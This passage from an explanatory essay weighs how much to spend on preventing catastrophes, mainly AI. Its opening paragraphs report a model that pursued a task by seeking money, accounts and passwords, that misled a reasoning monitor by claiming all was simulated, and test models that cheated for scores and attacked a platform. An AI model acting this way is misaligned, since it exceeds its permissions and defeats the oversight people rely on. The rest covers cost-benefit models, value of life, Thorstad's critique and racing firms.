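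*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument as a series of claims, including that some capable systems will develop goals that conflict with human ones, that some of these systems will seek power, and that people will permanently lose control as a result. The incidents support part of this argument. A trained model pursued its task in harmful ways that its developers did not want, and tried to get money, accounts and passwords because they were useful for the task. But people had set that task, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, no cooperation between models and no goal beyond the exercise. The incidents are not evidence that a model would try to keep power permanently, or that people could not have switched one off.

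They do support Carlsmith's concern that developers may choose a less safe system because it is more attractive to use. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Staff found the other version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

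The evidence on checkpoints is mixed. Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed how serious the problem was. One of its monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, would have flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the claim that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. So the same faulty reasoning could defeat two safeguards at once, as in the example of the five checkpoints. But the filters that Anthropic puts on its public models, which were deliberately left off for the tests, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

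There are also signs that developers can correct the behaviour. In a simulated version of the PyPI test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models did harm only after correctly writing that the systems were simulated, so the rate in real systems could be lower. Anthropic also simulated the attack OpenAI's models made on Hugging Face. None of Anthropic's ordinary models carried it out, but a version trained to get high scores by cheating did so in 38 per cent of runs.

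Counting these incidents cannot give us a probability of catastrophe. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious, but few of those records can have combined an open internet connection, missing safeguards and a task the model could not complete honestly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test that deliberately gave it internet access.

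The incidents should raise an estimate of catastrophe more if they would be surprising in a future where AI turns out well. Suppose someone previously put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent, and thinks such incidents are 90 per cent likely if a catastrophe is coming. If the incidents are also 60 per cent likely when people will correct the problems in time, the estimate should rise only to about 7 per cent. If the incidents are just 10 per cent likely in that case, it should rise to about 32 per cent. Carlsmith had written that AI systems might well cause increasingly serious trouble even in futures where people contain it, which is a reason to prefer the smaller increase.

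## How much prevention is worth paying for

A government that puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent still has to decide how much to spend on reducing it. Richard Posner, an American judge, suggested a rule of thumb in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). According to Resources' *The Case of the Menacing Asteroid*, the rule is that spending on prevention should equal the expected loss, which is the cost of the disaster multiplied by its probability.

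The amount worth spending depends heavily on the assumed cost of extinction and its probability. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) values everyone alive and 3 quadrillion future people at $50,000 each, which puts the cost of extinction at $150 quintillion. On that basis, spending up to $750 trillion a year to prevent an asteroid strike would be worthwhile, which is more than nine times the world economy. That sum implies a 1 in 200,000 chance of extinction each year. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* puts the chance from large asteroids at about 1 in 100 million a year, which would reduce the figure to $1.5 trillion.

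Posner's rule also leaves out how much the spending would reduce the danger. For the plastic-eating bacterium that has already reached every ocean, the expected loss is 10 million lives, or $100 trillion at $10 million a life, but spending on prevention would achieve nothing. The expected loss is roughly the most anyone should pay to remove a danger completely. How much to pay for a partial reduction depends on how much of the danger each extra dollar removes.

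In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) estimated the cost of preventing an asteroid impact large enough to cause extinction, which the Lifeboat Foundation reports as about $2.50 per year of life saved. The figure is low because it includes the lives of future people. Shulman and Thornley object to comparing such figures with what governments normally pay to save lives, because governments that funded everything that passed this comparison would spend far more than most citizens would accept. But Matheny also pointed out that the usual monetary values placed on a life would justify spending up to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity were going to die out within a generation. The United States was then spending about $4 million a year on detection.

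### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million, and removing the risk would prevent one death on average. The value of a statistical life is therefore $10 million for this group.

To estimate how much people would pay for a lower risk of death, economists ask them or observe their choices. Shulman and Thornley mention the prices people pay for smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, and the extra wages employers pay for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wages. For 2021, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

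The $10 million figure describes how people trade money against small risks. Nobody would sell their life for that amount, and the figure doesn't scale directly to large risks. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death probably can't pay $1 million to avoid a 1 in 10 risk, and would find each further dollar harder to give up long before reaching $1 million.

### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

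In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) begins by comparing AI with COVID-19. Americans gave up about 4 per cent of a year's GDP, mostly by working and shopping less, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of those at risk. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. Jones admits that nobody has shown 4 per cent to have been the right amount for COVID-19, so the comparison only suggests that spending large sums to reduce the risk from AI is not absurd.

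In the model, people face a single risk of extinction at the end of a period of about ten years. They divide their income between consumption and spending that lowers the risk, and they care only about their own lives. They should go on spending until the last dollar's worth of safety is worth no more to them than a dollar of consumption. Jones rearranges this condition into a formula for *s*, the share of income that they should spend:

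*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining years divided by yearly consumption. With a value of $10 million and consumption of $56,000, it is about 180. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious figure for effectiveness and 1 per cent for the risk:

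0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

So it could be worth spending at least 1.8 per cent of GDP. Effectiveness changes with the amount spent, however, because people can take the cheapest and most useful measures first. The full model therefore makes the risk depend on spending, *x*:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*)

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of it that money can remove, and α sets how fast the money works. In the baseline case δ₀ is 1 per cent, money can remove half of it, and spending one whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best share then comes out at 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The table shows what happens when Jones changes one assumption at a time:

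| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A statistical life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 per cent, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. No spending is worthwhile when the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it. Jones's approximate test multiplies three numbers: the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, the number of years, and the amount people would pay, in years of GDP, to remove all the removable risk. If the product is below 1, the best spending is zero. In the baseline case,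 the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the product would be 0.3.

These results, from a draft of March 2025, seem to be wrong by a factor of ten. Removing all the removable risk is worth 60 per cent of one year's income. But the baseline plan removes only two-thirds of that risk and costs 15.8 per cent of income for ten years, or 158 per cent of one year's income, so it costs more than it is worth. The draft measures the value of life in units of one year's consumption, but it doesn't multiply the yearly cost of prevention by the ten years people pay it.

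Correcting this has the same effect in the model as dividing the risk by ten. The best share is then 15.8 per cent for a 10 per cent risk, 8.3 per cent for a 5 per cent risk, and zero for a 1 per cent risk. The 1.8 per cent in the short formula becomes 0.18 per cent a year. A simpler argument by Jones still holds after the correction. At $10 million a life, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, or $5,000 a year for twenty years, which is about 6 per cent of American GDP per person. If their money removed the whole risk, people should pay up to that amount.

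### With and without future generations

Shulman and Thornley also leave future generations out of the calculation. They consider a ten-year American programme of better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, laboratory safety, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade.

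The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so an American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. Lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the low end of the official range, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it by 7 per cent a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. With the assumptions they consider more realistic, including a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or twenty times the cost.

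In the cautious version, the programme must lower the risk by about 0.06 percentage points to break even. The programme's pandemic measures can be justified without forecasting an unprecedented event. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures would cost.

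Shulman and Thornley have a political reason for leaving future people out of their cost-benefit analysis. If the loss of all future generations counts as morally overwhelming, it can justify extreme sacrifices for a tiny reduction in the risk, and voters would reject a government that demanded them. They also think such a government would reduce the risk little more than one that relied on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the most effective measures already pass that test.

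In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a planner who decides for humanity whether to build an AI that can do every job better than people. The planner takes the future into account, but discounts it by 3 per cent a year in their main case. In that case, the AI would raise economic growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year, and the planner should build it only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 per cent.

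That limit depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. In the main case, it loses value so quickly that even boundless wealth adds only a limited amount to human welfare, so the planner could lose far more than they could gain. If each doubling of consumption instead adds the same amount of welfare, the planner should accept a risk of up to 45 per cent. Economists have estimated this rate for individuals choosing between ordinary options, but applying their estimates to a choice between extinction and enormous wealth is a stretch. Growiec and Prettner themselves advise caution about this.

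Growiec and Prettner also ask how much the planner would pay to remove the danger if nobody could stop AI development. Even under the assumption more favourable to growth, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. At 30 per cent growth, the remaining eighth would exceed today's consumption within eight years, so the sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds. The figure is the most the planner would pay, not a proposed budget, because they assume that the payment removes the danger completely.

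### Several catastrophes at once

A government can't work out its total prevention budget by pricing each danger separately and adding the results. Suppose a country could prevent any one of four catastrophes for 30 per cent of its income, and preventing each is worth 40 per cent. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but all four together would cost 120 per cent of income. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting catastrophes* that a society should not necessarily prevent every catastrophe, even when the benefit of preventing each one exceeds the cost.

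One reason is that each project leaves people poorer, so paying for the next one reduces their welfare more. Another is that the value of a project depends on the other dangers people face. The American Economic Association gives the example of a society that removes the threat of catastrophic climate change while considering a defence against asteroids. People should then be somewhat more willing to live with the asteroid risk, so the defence is worth less than before, though it may still be worth buying.

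A measure can also remove less risk if another measure against the same danger is already in place. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak then causes an existential catastrophe, for a combined risk of 1 per cent. Safer research would halve the first probability and an early-warning network would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but whichever came second would remove only 0.25.

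Sometimes preventing one catastrophe makes it more valuable to prevent another. Protecting people from a pandemic, for example, is worth less if a nuclear war is likely to kill them soon afterwards. Governments therefore have to compare whole packages of measures, which is harder than approving projects one by one.

### Why governments may still spend too little

A lower risk of global catastrophe is a public good, meaning people benefit from it whether or not they paid for it. Suppose a measure would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points but cost $1 trillion. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, it is worth $646 billion to the United States, so the country would not buy it alone, although it would be well worth buying if other countries shared the cost. Each country would rather leave the expense to the others, as the philosopher David Thorstad points out in *High risk, low reward*.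 Individuals face the same problem, since someone who campaigns for safety bears much of the campaign's cost and gets a tiny part of the benefit. Similarly, an AI company keeps much of the profit from a risky system while people everywhere share the danger.

Elections may make this worse. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared American election results with government spending on natural disasters and found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. Daniel Drezner, who teaches a university course on the end of the world, gives a likely explanation. Voters rarely think about what would have happened otherwise, so politicians can hardly claim credit for preventing a disaster.

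Voters may be less short-sighted than this suggests. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* describes research from 2022 that found more support for preparedness than legislators expect. The two findings are compatible, because people may say they support preparedness without changing their votes over it. In that case, politicians who advertised their spending on preparedness might win more votes than they do now.

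The $15 figure does not apply to unprecedented catastrophes. Floods and storms happen often enough for researchers to measure how much damage preparation prevents, but nobody has comparable data on engineered pandemics or AI.

### Thorstad's critique

Some philosophers think that preventing extinction is far more important than these calculations suggest, because so many people could live in the future. Bostrom supposed in a 2013 paper that the Earth could support 10 million billion future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average, more than a person could save in almost any other way.

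Thorstad's main reply, in *High risk, low reward*, is that people who make such claims usually also believe the risk is high, and a high risk makes humanity's expected future short. If the chance of extinction is 20 per cent in every century and humanity survives this one, it can expect about five centuries in all, counting this one. Halving this century's risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of getting those five centuries, which is worth half a century of human life. If the risk is only 2 per cent a century, humanity can expect about fifty centuries if it survives this one, but halving this century's risk adds just 1 point to the chance of getting them, which is again worth half a century. On this model, even removing this century's risk completely is worth only one century of human life, which is a great deal but not astronomical.

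The conclusion changes if the danger soon passes. If the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent a century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century, because humanity will probably die out before the period ends. *High risk, low reward* finds little reason to expect a quick and lasting fall in risk from greater wisdom, space settlement, or the economic growth that some models predict will pay for safety. It leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period, which is a large omission because many of those most worried about AI expect humanity to be much safer if it survives that one danger.

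Thorstad (2023) adds in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that Bostrom's future is very hard to reach. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, existential risk would have to stay below about 2 in a million per century. The future population may also be much smaller than Bostrom supposes. If birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, demographers project only 20 to 30 billion more births in total.

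Toby Ord replied in comments on *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that Bostrom needs only a small chance that the risk will fall that far. The nautilus family has survived for 500 million years, so very low extinction rates do occur. A 1 in 400 chance that humanity lasts as long would by itself give an expected future of more than a million years. Ord accepts that if the risk stays high, the benefit of lowering it in the near future falls from "overwhelming" to "just 'large'".

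Ord's reply shows that a long future can't be ruled out, but it makes the value of prevention depend on the unlikely cases in which humanity lasts an extremely long time. Thorstad's argument is a good reason not to treat extinction as more important than all other problems combined. His argument hardly affects calculations that count only people alive today, as *High risk, low reward* acknowledges.

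### Pascal's mugging

Ord also suggests that critics might do better to question expected value itself when so much of it comes from extreme cases. Philosophers discuss this problem through a story called Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky described in 2007 and Bostrom later retold. A stranger with no weapon asks a man for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a billion lives in return. The man thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that this is true. The expected benefit is a thousandth of a life, so he keeps his wallet. The stranger then raises the promise to a billion billion lives. At the same odds, the expected benefit is now a million lives, so the man should hand over his wallet if he goes by expected value.

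He can answer that bigger promises are less believable. That answer works only if the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, and it is not obvious why it always should. Some philosophers, including Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton, would let him ignore any probability that is small enough. But people can divide a large risk into small ones. Suppose everyone ignores chances below 1 in a million, and 10,000 companies each release a bacterium with a 1 in 2 million chance of causing a famine. Every company ignores its own risk, but together they create a risk of about 1 in 200. Defenders of the threshold can say people should add up related risks before applying it, but then somebody has to decide which risks are related.

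The ordinary case for prevention does not depend on probabilities this small. Shulman and Thornley's programme is supposed to lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. An American's chance of dying on the road over ten years is about 1 in 800, and few people think that is too small to justify seat belts. Each million dollars spent on the programme would lower the risk by only about 1 in 400 million, but a small part of a road-safety budget also has a small effect, and it makes more sense to judge either budget as a whole.

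The objection is much stronger against Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point. A reduction of 1 in 100 million is too small for anyone to estimate, and it seems valuable only because it is multiplied by a huge number. A donor asked for money on that basis could reasonably want better evidence that the reduction was real.

### What else the money could buy

A programme can pass a cost-benefit test and still not be the best use of the money. Thorstad takes global health as the alternative. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that about $5,000 spent on mosquito nets saves a life, and Thorstad puts the best global health work at around $100 per year of life saved.

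Thorstad compares this with a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered a $250 billion biosecurity programme and assumed that it would lower the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1 per cent of its existing level. They used three estimates of that risk. Thorstad recalculates the cost on the assumptions that humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction from all causes each century and that the programme lowers the risk only in this century:

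| Risk of extinction from biological causes, per century | Original cost per year of life | Thorstad's cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |

All of the revised figures are above $100. If the total risk is 1 per cent a century, the highest estimate of biological risk makes the programme cheaper per year of life than global health spending, but the other two estimates put its cost well over $1,000. These figures include only the benefit of avoiding extinction, not the people the programme would save from smaller pandemics, which could be most of its value to anyone alive today.

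If Shulman and Thornley's programme lowered the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points, it would save an average of 5 million lives worldwide, at $80,000 each. A 0.5-point reduction would lower the cost to $16,000 each. A donor with $5,000 should therefore probably choose mosquito nets over the programme as a whole, though its best parts may save lives for much less than the average.

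Governments face a different choice. They could not spend $400 billion on nets at $5,000 a life, because that would mean saving 80 million people, and malaria kills roughly 600,000 a year. The American government is also unlikely to be choosing between pandemic prevention and nets for other countries. Its usual alternatives are transport and environmental rules, on which it will spend around $10 million to save one American life. Shulman and Thornley's programme would save American lives for about $2.2 million each, if it works as well as they assume.

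### How well the money works

None of these calculations uses a measured figure for how far spending would lower the risk. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and in the simulations he draws that fraction at random from between 0 and 99 per cent. Growiec and Prettner assume complete success. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume a 1 per cent reduction.

Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours. They think it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand of these worlds. This explains what the number means, but it isn't evidence that it is right. They say a full defence would need more space than they had, and they list many specific measures, some of which experts could test separately. For example, engineers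 can check how well a mask filters a virus. It is much harder to determine the effect of better masks on the chance of a pandemic that kills 5 billion people.

AI Impacts used spending on asteroids and climate change to estimate the cost of lowering the chance of human extinction by 0.01 per cent. It chose those two risks because information about them was available. But by its own figures, large asteroids have only a 0.0001 per cent chance of causing extinction in a century, so even perfect protection against them would achieve only a hundredth of that reduction. Astronomers can also count asteroids and calculate their orbits, so they know roughly how much safety a new telescope adds, whereas nobody can yet estimate how much a year of AI safety research adds.

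The estimated benefit of a programme depends less on the value assigned to a life than on how much the programme is thought to reduce the risk. Moving from the bottom to the top of the official American range for the value of a life little more than doubles the benefit, but estimates of the reduction in risk can easily differ by a factor of ten. If Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points instead of 0.1, the benefit to Americans on their cautious figures would be about $65 billion, less than a sixth of the cost.

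## How research and restraint could lower a risk, or raise it

Money spent on safety research lowers a risk only if it pays for work that nobody would have done otherwise and the researchers learn something true. The people who build the technology must then adopt the finding, and the resulting change must lower the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet.

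Suppose a foundation gives $1 million to each of 100 projects on the safety of plastic-eating bacteria. These success rates are invented:

| Step | Share that succeed | Projects left |
|---|---|---|
| The money pays for work that nobody would otherwise have done | 80% | 80 |
| The researchers learn something true about preventing a famine | 30% | 24 |
| Companies adopt the finding | 25% | 6 |

If each adopted finding removes 2 per cent of the remaining hazard, the six together lower the hazard rate by about 11 per cent. The other 94 projects change nothing. Doubling the adoption rate to 50 per cent would raise the reduction to about 22 per cent. A second $100 million would have the same effect only if there were another hundred projects as good as the first hundred, and enough biologists to run them. A regulator who made companies adopt proven fixes might achieve the same reduction for much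 less money.

Good work at one step is wasted if a later step fails. For example, Anthropic released Mythos 5 without the training exercises that might have made it safer. The last step is the hardest to measure, and the economist Li Gan points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured it for AI safety research.

Restraint can lower a risk without a new discovery, but only if people agree on a limit that covers whatever causes the danger, and keep to it.

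### Acting early or late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can still control a technology while it is new, but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. As Genus and Stirling (2018) quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". The bacteria company can easily redesign its strain before the first release, when its only evidence is a few months of tank tests. Ten years later, biologists may have found the dangerous mutation, but ports and waste companies will depend on the bacterium and lobby to keep it.

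Collingridge thought some control was possible. He recommended making decisions that people can correct later and keeping several options open so that nobody depends on a single technology. Genus and Stirling add that a system of many small units leaves more choices open than one with a few huge, specialised plants. A city could therefore try the bacterium in one bay and keep collecting plastic with nets everywhere else.

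*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that the dilemma is real but less disabling than it sounds. A new technology can have familiar dangers. Chemists already understand the pollutants from burning fuel, for example, so regulators don't have to wait years to find out what a new engine emits. Regulators have also done fairly well with risks from research itself, and with systems such as nuclear power and aviation that have precautions built into their equipment and routines. They have struggled more when a danger works in a new way, when it depends on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology's abilities are broad and poorly defined. Advanced AI seems to have all three features.

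The article also notes that regulation often starts late and then catches up, which works only if nothing collapses in the meantime. Sometimes theory reveals a danger earlier. Nielsen mentions mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms that are built from mirror images of normal molecules and that immune systems might fail to recognise. Many of the scientists who had been trying to create them publicly gave up the work.

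In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord considers which kinds of work people should do first. Someone who spends ten years on one way of making AI safe may find that the danger lay elsewhere, or that AI companies would have done the work anyway. Ord calls this problem nearsightedness, because distant dangers are hard to see clearly. He thinks research on a specific danger could easily be worth less than a tenth as much now as it would be later.

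Other work is worth more when done early. Changing direction sooner saves more wasted effort, skills learned early are useful for longer, and an hour spent recruiting might bring in a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to happen in sequence. If a strain's mutations take three years to appear, 36 teams can't get the answer in a month. Ord was least sure about this last point, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

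Ord concluded that people worried about existential risk should spend the decade to 2024 mainly building up skills, money and influence, and leave most research on specific dangers until later. He still wanted some early research, to find out whether a danger was credible and to win academic respect for the subject. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, and AI has since progressed faster than many forecasters expected. His argument now supports specific research on AI, but still supports general preparation for dangers that nobody can yet describe.

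### When people can learn from mistakes

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought people put too much effort into anticipating dangers. Days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he objected in *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979) to the idea that nobody should try anything without a guarantee against mistakes. He argued that people learn from mistakes, and that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. He put more trust in resilience, reasoning that people can imagine far more dangers than occur, and that guarding against all of them uses up the resources needed to deal with a surprise.

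Suppose engineers can think of 100 possible faults in a new recycling plant, and only one will occur. Preventing each fault costs $10 million, and repairing one costs $200 million. Preventing all of them would cost $1 billion, so the owner saves $800 million by waiting for the fault and repairing it.

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky extends the argument to whole societies, claiming that taking risks makes them richer and that richer societies are safer. In a review of the book, Martin Katzman agreed that this was true on average, but pointed out that people lived longer in Utah than in wealthier Nevada. He thought anticipation worked well for familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic. For unfamiliar technologies, whose failures are hard to foresee, he thought a general ability to respond might be the better investment.

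But if the fault that occurs kills everyone, nobody will be left to repair it. Bostrom therefore argues that people cannot deal with existential risks by waiting for one to happen and learning from it. Wildavsky accepted part of this reasoning. In his 1979 letter, he still favored guarding against the most likely or most dangerous troubles. Wildavsky and Weiner had also written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that if the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, people would need to "anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover".

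The reply applies fully to extinction and to a permanent loss of control, but only partly to disasters that leave survivors, since grain stores could still save many people from the plankton famine. It does not justify trying to anticipate every fault in a recycling plant, and Wildavsky seems to be largely right about ordinary technology.

### Safety knowledge that builds up

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which lowers the hazard rate from then on:

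hazard rate = (*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of spending another month with a model as capable as the current one, and *k* is the danger of each further step to a stronger model. Both normally grow as AI improves. Whenever *S* rises by about 0.69, the hazard rate halves. If researchers make a discovery that halves it in month 3 of an 18-month period, people benefit for fifteen months, compared with three if the discovery comes in month 15.

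The numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. An AI that can fully automate software engineering develops within 18 months into one that outdoes top experts at virtually every mental task. If the company goes at full speed, there is a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control along the way. It normally uses 50 per cent of its computing power for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for customers. Gan then moves some of the customers' share to safety, so that they lose 11.5 per cent of the value of their services over the period:

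| Share of computing power for safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| More than a third at first, falling to 5% by the halfway point | 51% |

If the chance at full speed is 25 per cent instead, the plan in the last row lowers it to 14 per cent. In both cases the plan cuts the total hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over the whole period, by just under half. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−total hazard), so cutting the total hazard from 1.39 to 0.71 lowers the chance from 75 to 51 per cent, and cutting it from 0.29 to 0.15 lowers the chance from 25 to 14 per cent.

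That cut depends on a judgement about how well safety research works. The AI Futures Project judged that a stricter safety regime would lower the risk from 75 per cent to 40 per cent. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues, and calculates how productive the research must be to achieve it. Even at its normal 5 per cent share, the research would have to halve the hazard rate about every eight months. If it achieves much less than that, the plan will also lower the risk by much less. Gan writes that the results "are not estimates", so they are not evidence that safety research would halve the danger.

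The model is more useful for showing what follows from different assumptions. Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but also exposes people to each level of AI for longer. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the extra knowledge matters much more than the longer exposure. If it were less than about 16 per cent as productive as that, slowing capability research would by itself increase the risk.

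Gan advises spending early and Ord advises waiting, but they start from different assumptions. In Gan's main case, knowledge keeps its full value as AI gets stronger, whereas Ord expects much early work to miss its target. Gan finds that waiting could be better only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the 18 months. That might happen if researchers have to study stronger models before they can learn to control them.

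*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers a more drastic plan, in which the company first puts all its computing power into safety and starts its original development path later. Its computing power quadruples every year, so after a one-year delay it can develop AI at the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. One version of the plan leaves an 8 per cent risk, but customers get nothing for two years, and Gan again has to assume a minimum productivity for safety research.

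### Safety work that speeds up the technology

Safety research can also make a technology easier to sell. Nielsen argues that alignment work, which tries to make AI do what its developers intend, lowers the risk of losing control but makes powerful AI more practical as a business. Companies then develop it sooner, and other people can misuse it. He doubts that built-in safeguards will prevent this misuse. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars was enough to retrain an openly available model to be far more helpful in making pandemic viruses.

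Whether such work does more harm than good depends on which danger is larger. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent from loss of control and 2 per cent from misuse. Suppose also that a discovery halves the first but increases the second by half, because powerful AI arrives before governments are ready. The total falls from 10 to 7 per cent. If the starting figures were reversed, the total would rise from 10 to 13 per cent.

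A reader of Nielsen's essay replied that developers might align AI so well that it would refuse to create technologies society could not handle. Such refusals would also reduce misuse, but only if nobody built a model that would comply or retrained an existing one to do so.

Faster progress also leaves less time for other safety work. If that work halves the hazard rate every eight months, as Gan assumes, a discovery that brings every stage of AI forward by two months must cut the hazard rate by about 16 per cent to make up for the lost time. The required cut would be smaller if faster progress meant spending less time with each dangerous model.

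When safety work also advances capability, that side effect can be useful if a regulator controls the pace. In Gan's model, it lets the regulator move more computing power into safety and still meet a deadline for progress. The side effect is more dangerous when companies can use every improvement to go faster.

### Rivals who race

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies would slow down out of self-interest, without a government forcing them. Each company chooses how fast to advance its capability, from zero up to a maximum speed. Safety advances at a constant speed, a fraction *g* of that maximum. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, a company's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a smaller rate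 β as its rival's capability rises.

They compare two strategies. Companies that race always go at full speed. Under pacing, a leader that is not too far ahead of safety may pause while its rival and safety catch up, after which both companies advance only as fast as safety does. Racing is the only one of the two that can last when the hazard rate is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), and pacing is the only one when it is above (1 − *g*)α. In between, either can last. The table uses α = 2 and β = 1, and assumes that the hazard rate is the same however far ahead of safety the leader gets:

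| Speed of safety progress | Only racing lasts | Either can last | Only pacing lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the companies' top speed | Hazard rate below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Above 1 |
| Nine-tenths of their top speed | Below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Above 0.2 |

Faster safety progress helps the companies cooperate even when the danger is fairly small, mainly because it reduces the growth they lose through pacing.

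In the middle range, both companies would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about by slowing down on its own. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses about 1.5 per cent of its expected profits. Secrecy makes cooperation harder, because if companies see each other's models only after a delay, one that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In much of the middle range, pacing therefore lasts only if the delay is short enough.

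Both companies in the model know the hazard rate, and neither cares about harm to anyone else. Real executives would have more reason to slow down if they cared about other people, but no reason to if they thought the danger was negligible.

Slowing down can increase the risk if it gives the lead to a less careful rival. Suppose a careful company has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it develops a powerful AI first, and its rival has a 20 per cent chance. With a 60 per cent chance that the careful company is first, the total risk is 11 per cent. The company then slows down and cuts its own risk to 2 per cent:

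| Chance that the careful company is still first | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 60% | 9.2% |
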